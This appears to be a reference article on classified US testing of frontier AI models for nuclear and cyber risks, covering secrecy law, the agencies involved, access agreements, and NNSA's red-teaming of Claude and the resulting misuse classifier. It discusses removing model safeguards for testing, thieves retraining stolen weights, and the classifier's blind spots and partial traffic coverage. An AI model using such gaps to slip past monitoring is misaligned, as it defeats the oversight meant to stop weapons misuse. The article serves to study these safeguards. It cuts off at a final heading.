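# Classified Evaluation of Frontier AI by National Laboratories and Security Agencies

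## Classified information and the agencies that can test AI against it

Classified evaluation of frontier AI is the testing of advanced AI models by people with government clearances, where the questions, setting, results or pass mark are secret. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most testing of these models needs no secret information. For example, a developer or a university group can check whether a model writes working software. Help with nuclear weapons or attacks on government networks is harder to judge, because the facts needed to recognise a dangerous answer are often secret. In the United States, the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, the National Security Agency and a testing centre in the Commerce Department do most of this classified testing.

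A tester who asks an AI model how part of a nuclear weapon works can grade the answer only by knowing the correct one, which is secret. The grade may be secret too. If a weapons designer marks the model's answer correct, anyone who has both the answer and the grade has a piece of weapon design. Saying which paragraph is wrong reveals nearly as much. The company that built the model therefore needs a weapons designer to grade the answer, but the designer may not be free to share the grade with the company.

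### Two systems of secrecy

Ordinary government secrets are called "national security information", and the President sets the rules for them. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees the system, described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. Under the order, information becomes secret only when an official with the right authority classifies it. The government must own, produce or control the information, or have had someone produce it on its behalf. The information must also fall in a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or the weak points of infrastructure, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. An official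 who has significant doubt about classifying information may not do so. Classification normally ends after ten years, or up to twenty-five for more sensitive material, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

Information about nuclear weapons has its own classification system under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The *Introduction* to the Energy Department's rules in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. No official has to act for this information to be classified, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". New information that fits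 the definition counts as classified until the Director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. Documents containing Restricted Data are never automatically declassified with the passage of time.

Read literally, that definition would cover a good deal of physics, but the department narrows it in practice through the presumptions and criteria in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are categories that agencies have removed from it). Basic science and the general effects of nuclear weapons are presumed unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are presumed classified. For new information, the Director considers, among other things, whether informed observers already know it so well that classifying it would discredit the system, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group, and whether the public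 would benefit from having it. Here too, information is not classified if there is significant doubt.

### How public facts add up to a secret

Both systems let officials classify a collection of facts that are individually public. Under the Obama administration's order, the collection must reveal an additional connection that no item reveals alone, and that connection must meet the usual tests for secrecy. For nuclear information, the eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* distinguishes "association" from "compilation". Association means that two or more unclassified facts, combined in a particular way, make a classified statement. Compilation means that a large number of often similar items merit classification together because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

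Compilation matters more for language models than for most technologies because they routinely gather scattered facts and arrange them to answer a question. It also affects the test itself, since a hundred harmless-looking questions could together reveal which gaps in public knowledge worry the government. Officials never mark a nuclear compilation paragraph by paragraph, because no single paragraph contains the secret, and this makes it hard to extract a version for uncleared readers.

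The eCFR rules acknowledge that open literature may contain information that is still classified, so reviewers have to check text drawn from it. A developer who finds a model's answer on a public website therefore knows that the answer was easy to find, but not whether it is true or unclassified, and cleared staff are generally not free to tell them.

### Clearances, need to know and secure places

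Both systems grade secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the harm that disclosure could cause. The standard for Top Secret is "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. A clearance is the government's decision that a person or facility may hold secrets up to a given level. The Energy Department calls its clearances L and Q. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, an L requires the kind of investigation that other agencies carry out for a Secret clearance, and a Q the kind for Top Secret. However, the department treats Restricted Data as more sensitive than national security information and requires a Q for Secret Restricted Data. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule reproduced by FindLaw, someone with an L may see Secret national security information but only Confidential Restricted Data.

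A clearance alone does not give its holder access to classified information. The holder must also have a need to know, meaning that official duties require access to the particular information. The owner of especially sensitive material can add further conditions, such as a polygraph. For example, an AI company might well employ a former officer with a current Top Secret clearance, and the Department of Energy could convert that clearance to a Q clearance without a new investigation if the last one was less than five years old. She still could not see how her company's model performed in a classified test unless someone in government decided that her job required it.

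Classified information must also be kept in an approved place, which for AI means on approved computers. Typing a classified question into a company's public chatbot would send it to computers that aren't approved to hold it. ISOO's rules for national security information have separate provisions on storage areas, technical security and networks. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for nuclear secrets classified as Secret Restricted Data, which it set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson, in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, called it the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorization for data of this type.

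### Can a model's own answer be Restricted Data?

No cleared person writes an AI model's answer, and the model's developer may never have held classified information. For national security information, these facts nearly settle whether the government can classify the answer. If a company's model writes out an attack on a computer network while working for the company on the company's machines, no official can classify the text, however dangerous it is, because the government neither owns nor controls it. An agency can classify its own questions, set-up and findings. ISOO has begun to issue guidance on handling classified information with AI, but ISOO (2026) acknowledges that the technology and its adoption often move faster than guidance can.

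Information can be Restricted Data even if the government does not own it. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it worked only from public sources. Their main precedent is a close parallel from 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it set out together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

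Criminal liability for communicating Restricted Data requires an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help establish that "reason to believe". If courts agreed, the developers who speak most openly about the danger would face the greatest risk of liability, which seems a poor incentive.

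Their argument is strong on the definition and weaker on procedure. They grant that the *Progressive* ruling is not binding. Their post does not discuss the eCFR provisions under which the Energy Department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data only in a written decision signed by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. Neither can delegate the decision, and the department must then publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, though the notice need not give details.

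That requirement is hard to reconcile with "born secret". One way to do so is to separate old facts from new ones, though this is an inference from the rules, whose definitions don't mention AI. The rules treat "information" as the facts themselves, whatever the medium. If a model reproduces a fact that the department already holds to be Restricted Data, the fact stays Restricted Data, and a person trained in classification can mark the printout using the right guide. If the model instead arrives at something that no guide covers, on a company's own machines, the classification decision would go to the Secretary or the Deputy.

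The same prompt, run inside a weapons laboratory as part of a government test, would produce the government's own information, which goes through a lower-level process. If no classification guide applied, the Director of the Office of Classification would have 90 days to decide under the eCFR rules. In the meantime, the laboratory would have to protect the output as at least Secret Restricted Data. In either setting, the Director has to consider how widely known the information is. Wide availability would count against classification, so an answer that a popular chatbot gives to anyone would be hard to classify.

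Zhang and Henderson think that a model's published weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, might themselves be "born secret" if users could retrieve nuclear information from them. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and filters it, perhaps only the outputs would be "born secret." *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects text that a language model generates but not the model's weights. If so, restrictions on a chatbot's answers would be harder for the government to defend in court than restrictions on weights.

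### Who holds the answers

NNSA relies on the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories for its weapons science. They have design data that no company may hold, and staff who have spent their careers working with it. Some of that data is hard to share even among the three. When they built a joint language model, they exchanged the weights and kept the data at their own sites, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who led the project, said that commercial models often fall short on NNSA's questions because they have no access to such data. This is mild reassurance at best, since a model that lacks the knowledge to help a weapons designer might still help a beginner. NNSA has also tested models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for nuclear risk. But the laboratories do not lead in AI itself.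 The government "can no longer set the pace", NNSA head Brandon Williams told an audience, according to FedScoop.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it can know how foreign services break into systems and which weaknesses in those systems remain undisclosed. If a company's model breaks into a practice network, the NSA is better placed than the company to judge whether the same attack would work on a defended military network. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director determines which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The agency also publishes open advice through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, such as the guidance on protecting training data described in HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*.

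The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. Its advantages over any one company are that it can compare models from rival developers and that it has standing contact with the agencies that hold classified information. It has this contact through a taskforce it chairs, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as of November 2024, including the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

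A 2024 presidential directive, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, instructed the Energy Department to seek the means to test AI models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risk. The department was to act mainly through NNSA, in close coordination with the NSA and CAISI's predecessor. The plan included classified tests that draw on Restricted Data.

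### What the tests measure, and who needs the result

An evaluation tests what a model can or will do under stated conditions. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators usually want to know the uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. If someone has a chance *p*₀ of completing a task unaided and *p*₁ with the model's help, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. For example, a hypothetical model might raise a student's chance from 5% to 25%, an uplift of 20 percentage points, but raise an expert's only from 90% to 91%.

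Nobody can run that experiment to the end for nuclear weapons, so evaluators have to estimate uplift from the quality of the model's answers. Evaluators with the necessary security clearances know from classified information which public accounts of weapon design are wrong and would mislead an unaided reader, which helps them estimate *p*₀. They can also tell whether a model repeats or corrects those errors, which helps them estimate *p*₁. An uncleared tester comparing the model with the best available websites could get both wrong.

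The result may then be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release to the public partly because it gives no meaningful help towards a nuclear weapon. If the evidence for this is a classified evaluation, a reader can follow the argument as far as the test but has to take the test itself on trust.

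Three groups need the finding. The developer has to decide whether to release the model, retrain it or add filters, and may have few cleared staff or none. Civilian regulators and legislators may have legal duties concerning the model while their staff have no right to read the classified report. The public, which would bear the consequences of a mistake, has no clearance.

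## How a frontier model reaches cleared evaluators

In the United States, cleared evaluators get a company's unreleased model because the company agrees to provide it. Government staff need the developer's consent to use a model that stays on the developer's servers, though they can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, without asking. The terms of the agreement affect which version the evaluators get, where it runs, who may use it and what the government keeps afterwards.

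### The agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements build on the earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

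Any changes a company makes to its product as a result are voluntary. CAISI's position is also less secure than its list of partners suggests. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never formally authorised it. A later commerce secretary could therefore reshape it, much as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The public figure does not show how many were classified. NIST says only that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the three companies' models will undergo such tests. NIST's weaker wording is the safer guide to what the companies have agreed.

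### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI is AI companies' main point of contact in government, but it has no weapons designers of its own and reaches them through the TRAINS taskforce. The taskforce's founding members included the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Homeland Security (with its cybersecurity agency, CISA), and the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI.

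Members contribute specialists, equipment and money to the taskforce, according to NIST. They develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The subjects include nuclear and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, but NIST does not name the new members. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

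### Which version the company hands over

Developers use training and filters to make public chatbots refuse many questions about weapons. A weapons designer who gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about what information the model could provide without them. Users sometimes get around safeguards, and a thief who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards with further training. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

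If a model gives a dangerous answer with its safeguards off, evaluators have to repeat the question with them on to learn whether the public product is dangerous. Removing safeguards also may not reveal everything a model can do. President Biden's 2024 directive on AI, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), provided for testing models for nuclear risks without significant modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a chosen set of examples. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

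The timing of the handover also matters because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. Suppose a company hands over a version in March, trains it for two more months, and releases the result in May. Evaluators can infer little about the May version from a reassuring March result unless the company can show that the two hardly differ. The agreements allow tests after release, but by then the public would already have the model.

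### Remote access or a copy in a secure cloud

Evaluators can connect to a model on the company's servers or run a copy on government-approved computers. The copy can run in a Top Secret cloud, a group of data centres approved for information classified up to Top Secret and cut off from the public internet.

Remote access is quick. The company opens an account, perhaps with the filters off, and the evaluators can use the newest version with all its tools. The weights stay with the company, which can watch for misuse and close the account. The government must trust the company with its questions, none of which can be classified. Even a set of unclassified questions may be too revealing to send, because unclassified items can reveal classified information when combined. The evaluators must also trust the company that the model answering them is the one it plans to release, and they may be unable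 to repeat a test once the company retires that version.

An evaluator can still keep part of a remote test secret by asking an unclassified question, carrying the answer into a secure room and grading it there against classified data. This works well when the answers are poor. But if the model describes a weapon component correctly and in detail, the company's servers may now hold Restricted Data, and cleared staff may have to find and erase every copy. Remote access is therefore least suitable for models likely to give such answers, which are also the models that most need a classified test.

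With a copy of the model in a secure cloud, evaluators can ask it classified questions, give it classified documents and keep the answers private. The company must trust the government with the weights, which are probably its most valuable property. NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum, warns that foreign states seek "critical technical artifacts" that would make a powerful AI system much cheaper to recreate. Each additional site that holds the weights gives spies another target. The company also can't see what the evaluators do with the model.

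A model on an isolated network can't search the web or call outside software unless someone builds a substitute, so it may perform worse than the public version. That is a serious weakness in a test of how much the model could help a real attacker, who would have those tools. The evaluators may also be testing an old version, since every update needs a new transfer and perhaps a new security approval. If approval and installation took three months, testing took another month, and the company replaced its leading model every four months, the results would arrive just as the model was replaced.

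For nuclear tests, a Top Secret cloud would also need approval for Restricted Data, and NNSA did not announce its own cloud for such data until June 2026. Biden's plan for nuclear testing relied on moving models to government facilities. The plan called for NNSA to develop "technical and legal tooling" to transfer the government's own models, open-weight models and companies' proprietary models quickly and securely.

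Using both methods would be a sensible compromise. Evaluators could run a broad set of unclassified questions remotely on the latest version, then use a hosted copy for questions that require classified information. If the hosted copy did much worse than the latest version on the unclassified set, they would know that the missing tools or the older version had affected the result.

### Who may take part

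Testing a model's nuclear weapons capabilities requires expertise in weapons and skill at getting the best performance out of language models, and few people have both. A weapons designer with a Q clearance may never have used a frontier model without its safeguards, while a CAISI engineer who does so every week may lack the clearance or the need to know. Without the engineer's help, the designer might conclude that the model lacks knowledge that a better prompt would have revealed.

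The developer's engineers know the model best, but those without clearance can't watch a classified session or read its records. If the hosted model started giving garbled answers to long classified documents, for example, these engineers would have to diagnose the fault from the evaluators' general description, or from an attempt to reproduce it with an unclassified document of the same length.

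### What happens to logs and weights

Test logs contain the questions, the answers and perhaps the grades. If the questions are classified, the logs stay on approved computers and the developer can't have them. If evaluators access the model remotely, the developer's servers may record every exchange. The agreement then has to specify how long the developer keeps these records, which employees can read them and whether it may train future models on them. Training on them would spoil the test, since the next model might have memorised the answers.

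Running a model does not change its weights, so a company could in principle ask the government to delete its copy after the evaluation. But if evaluators fine-tuned the model on Restricted Data to see how much better it became, the changed weights might contain that data. The laboratory could not return them to a company that isn't cleared to hold the data, so it would have to destroy them or keep them under guard.

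CAISI's public announcement gives no terms for deletion, return or retention. A commenter on a LessWrong post of the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) predicted that at least one agency would "quietly keep a copy for internal use", but offered no evidence. The suspicion isn't absurd, because the agencies that test frontier models also want to use them. A company could reduce the risk by insisting on a deletion date and a cleared witness, or by installing the model in a cloud account that only the evaluators can use.

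### What NSM-25 asked for

In NSM-25, Biden divided the testing by subject. CAISI's predecessor was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and other non-nuclear risks, while the Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risk. The NSA was to build a classified cyber test. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI's predecessor were to plan classified biological and chemical tests. Any agency that tested a model had to share the results with CAISI's predecessor within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

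The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The Energy Department had 120 days to seek the ability to run classified and unclassified tests. It was to write automated tests, update them regularly, and build an interface for human red-teaming. It had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish that evaluation within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level.

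The department also had to report to the President within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Each report was to summarise the evaluations, recommend any corrective action and state whether the methods were good enough. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the role as leading nuclear safety tests of frontier models "on behalf of the U.S. government". The earliest of these deadlines was 21 February 2025, a month after Trump succeeded Biden.

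### What replaced it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened American AI adoption with "ideological mandates". That complaint is about how the government uses AI and gives no reason to stop testing whether a company's model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

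Nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 replaces the nuclear testing task. The words "nuclear", "radiological" and "Restricted Data" do not appear in it, and neither do the names of NNSA and CAISI. Several provisions come close, but they have other purposes:

| Nuclear task under NSM-25 | Nearest public provision in NSPM-11 | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities for classified and unclassified tests | A roadmap for high-security computing, including an AI test range, within 90 days | The range is for "national security use cases" and depends on funding |
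| An interface for human red-teaming | Joint red-team exercises with willing companies, within 120 days | The aim is to protect the companies' technology |
| Automated tests, updated regularly | Standard testing methods from the Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence, within 120 days | The Energy Department has no assigned part |
| Transfer of models to test facilities | Exchanges of AI data and models among security agencies, within 120 days | The exchanges serve the agencies' own missions |
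| Annual report to the President | None | |

The standard testing methods are the most likely substitute, since they could include questions about weapons. But their stated scope includes checking and maintaining "high-security AI systems", which suggests that the main concern is whether the government's own AI works properly.

NNSA may still be assigned to test models for nuclear risks in secret, because Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which would have been by 3 September 2026. NSM-25 had a classified annex too, but Biden put the nuclear task in the public text, so the task's existence evidently did not need to be secret. If the task is now in the annex, people without clearances can no longer tell whether anyone has a duty to carry out these tests.

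NSPM-11 leaves the Energy Department's legal powers intact, so NNSA can keep testing if it chooses to and companies cooperate. But the department has lost, at least in public, the instruction to test, the deadline and the annual report. The TRAINS taskforce is in a similar position. NIST presented it in 2024 as a way to carry out NSM-25, and its latest public membership figure dates from a month before the rescission. CAISI's agreements are less exposed because they follow the commerce secretary's directives.

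Trump's memorandum also links testing to a company's other dealings with the government. Security agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies bars companies from being able to disable an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements." If a company had a dispute with the Pentagon, any testing under such a contract might need an exception.

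### Bills for a testing programme in law

A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The most far-reaching proposed statute is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme offering standardised and classified testing, according to AGORA's summary.

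Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part. They might have to hand over code, weights and training data on request, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, according to another tracker, Legisletter. Companies could then no longer protect their weights by insisting on remote access. The government could test models from reluctant developers, but it would also have to guard the weights of every major American developer, which would make its test facilities a prime target for foreign spies.

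The ATOMIC Act, a narrower House bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, comes closest to restoring the task that NSM-25 gave the Energy Department. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a local radio report from Utah, the national laboratories would test whether a model can produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass its safeguards, deceive people or act unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The bill would cover only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, and the programme would last seven years.

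Two other proposals would give the Energy Department a role in AI testing without focusing on nuclear risk. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also create a testbed programme run by the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation. The Future of AI Innovation Act would set up similar testbeds that draw on the national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. A Senate committee approved an earlier version of that bill in 2024, but it did not become law.

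None of these proposals had become law by the autumn of 2026. Legisletter lists no action on the Hawley and Blumenthal bill since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

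*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new majority's plans for AI were still unclear at the start of December, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to keep the subject in their own committees.

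## Nuclear and radiological tests by the Department of Energy

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in April 2024, six months before President Biden signed NSM-25. The arrangement was voluntary, since no law or presidential order yet called for such testing. It remains the best documented test of a commercial AI model for nuclear risks, although the findings are secret. It also led to a misuse classifier, a program that flags conversations with Claude that look like work on nuclear weapons. Anthropic published accuracy figures for this program, so outsiders can examine at least one product of the secret work.

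### The tests of Claude

Anthropic disclosed the tests in November 2024, in the Axios article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA specialists had been testing whether people could misuse Claude for purposes such as developing a weapon. They worked in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for any frontier model. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

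NNSA was also interested in radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Wendin Smith, who was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the agency, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five months before the disclosure, so NNSA was testing, at least in part, a model the public already had. A bad result could have led Anthropic to add filters or withdraw the model, but it could not have prevented the release.

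The work continued after the pilot. In an August 2025 technical post, Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming "Claude models in a secure environment" and that Anthropic and NNSA were still working together on evaluations. The post does not name the later models.

### What is public about the method

Little is public beyond the broad outline. NNSA's own staff did the testing by red-teaming and used what they learned to write a list of warning signs. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

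The questions and scores are not public. There may not have been a pass mark, because red-teaming is often exploratory work in which a specialist follows up whatever looks worrying and then writes an assessment. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says how many testers took part, how many hours they spent, or whether they used a version of Claude without its safeguards. If the safeguards were on, a lack of dangerous answers could mean only that Claude refused to respond.

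Anthropic is much more open about its own tests for chemical and biological weapons than about NNSA's nuclear tests. It publishes the scale experts use to rate the model's help, from 0 for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search to 4 for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Readers can therefore dispute the scale or the ratings, which they can't do for the nuclear tests because nothing comparable is published.

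The decision to build a classifier is weak evidence about the results. NNSA may have found that Claude could already say things it should not, or Claude may have done badly and the two organisations wanted a defence in place before a better model arrived. Anthropic wrote in its post of keeping "a close eye" on models as they become more capable, which fits either explanation.

### Building the misuse classifier

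NNSA used what its staff had learned from red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic's post describes the list but does not reproduce it.

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. It should flag a request for help with a weapon, but not a student's question about why a reactor needs a coolant.

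To check the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations with known labels. It could not share its users' private chats with a government agency, and NNSA could not share secrets, so they used synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300.

Each prompt had an expected label of harmful or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the classifier's scores against those labels. Anthropic adjusted its approach in response to NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

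NNSA's check gives the labels more authority than Anthropic could have given them alone, but it can't show whether the list of indicators is complete. If the clearest sign of weapons work is itself secret and NNSA left it off the list for that reason, the classifier would have no instruction to look for it, and Anthropic would have no reason to include it in test prompts. The classifier could then miss every conversation containing that sign without lowering its test score.

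Anthropic was already using the classifier when it announced it in August 2025. The company's short announcement describes it as part of the broader system for identifying misuse of Claude. The technical post describes it more modestly, as an "experimental addition" that monitors "a percentage of Claude traffic", and doesn't give the percentage. If the classifier monitored one conversation in ten, for example, and detected 95% of the harmful ones among them, it would detect fewer than 10% of all harmful conversations.

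### The accuracy figures

The announcement gave the classifier's accuracy as 96%. According to the technical post, it labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described these misses as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later ran a correction.

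Anthropic did not give the number of benign prompts, but the three figures are enough to estimate their share. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts and made no other errors, and its error rate across the whole test set was 3.8%. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the set (0.038 ÷ 0.052), and benign prompts about 27%. If the set had 300 prompts, roughly 220 would have been harmful, of which the classifier would have missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 would have been benign.

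Anthropic generated the 220 harmful prompts from NNSA's examples. If they had been a random sample of harmful conversations, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 91% and 97%. But many of them may resemble each other, and people with something to hide may phrase their questions quite differently. Anthropic also refined its approach between rounds, and according to Axios it used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. The post does not say whether the prompts behind the published figures had also been used in that refinement. If they had, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

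The 96% figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in practice. On real traffic, even a program that never flagged anything would score far above 96%.

### False alarms in a million conversations

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose Claude has one million conversations, ten of which are harmful, and the classifier catches nine or ten of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so less than 1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

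More generally, if *r* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*d r* ÷ (*d r* + *f* (1 − *r*)).

When harmful conversations are very rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters much more than the detection rate *d*. In the example, raising *d* from 94.8% to 100% would catch about 0.5 more harmful conversations, while cutting *f* to 0.01% would spare reviewers 900 false flags. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

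Anthropic's test recorded no false alarms, but it included so few benign prompts that the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent. If that rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent benign prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *f*, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*. With 80 benign prompts, the limit is a little under 4%.

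The table applies this to the hypothetical million conversations, assuming 80 benign test prompts and a detection rate of 94.8%.

| True false-alarm rate | Chance that the test shows no false alarms | False flags in a million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 37,000 | 0.03% |

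A classifier that produced 10,000 false flags would still have passed the test with a perfect record nearly half the time. To show at the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false flags. Showing that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000, which is too many for NNSA to check the labels by hand. The practical way to measure such a low rate is to run the classifier on real conversations and review what it flags.

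When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then reviewed several flagged conversations together, a step it calls hierarchical summarization, and the added context allowed it to correctly identify these exchanges as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no false-alarm rate for that traffic.

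A second step can make a mediocre classifier workable. In the hypothetical example, suppose the second step cleared 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones. Reviewers would then have about ten false flags and nine true ones, which a small team could read in an afternoon. The classifier can therefore still be worth using despite its 1,000 false flags, but a single flag isn't enough reason to block a user or report anyone.

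The best evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations outside its own test is that it flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude during routine work. The red-teamers did not know the classifier was running, so they could not have tailored their prompts to it. But these employees were trying to look dangerous, which a real proliferator would avoid. The post gives no example of an outsider caught seeking help with a weapon.

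### The 2026 break between Anthropic and the government

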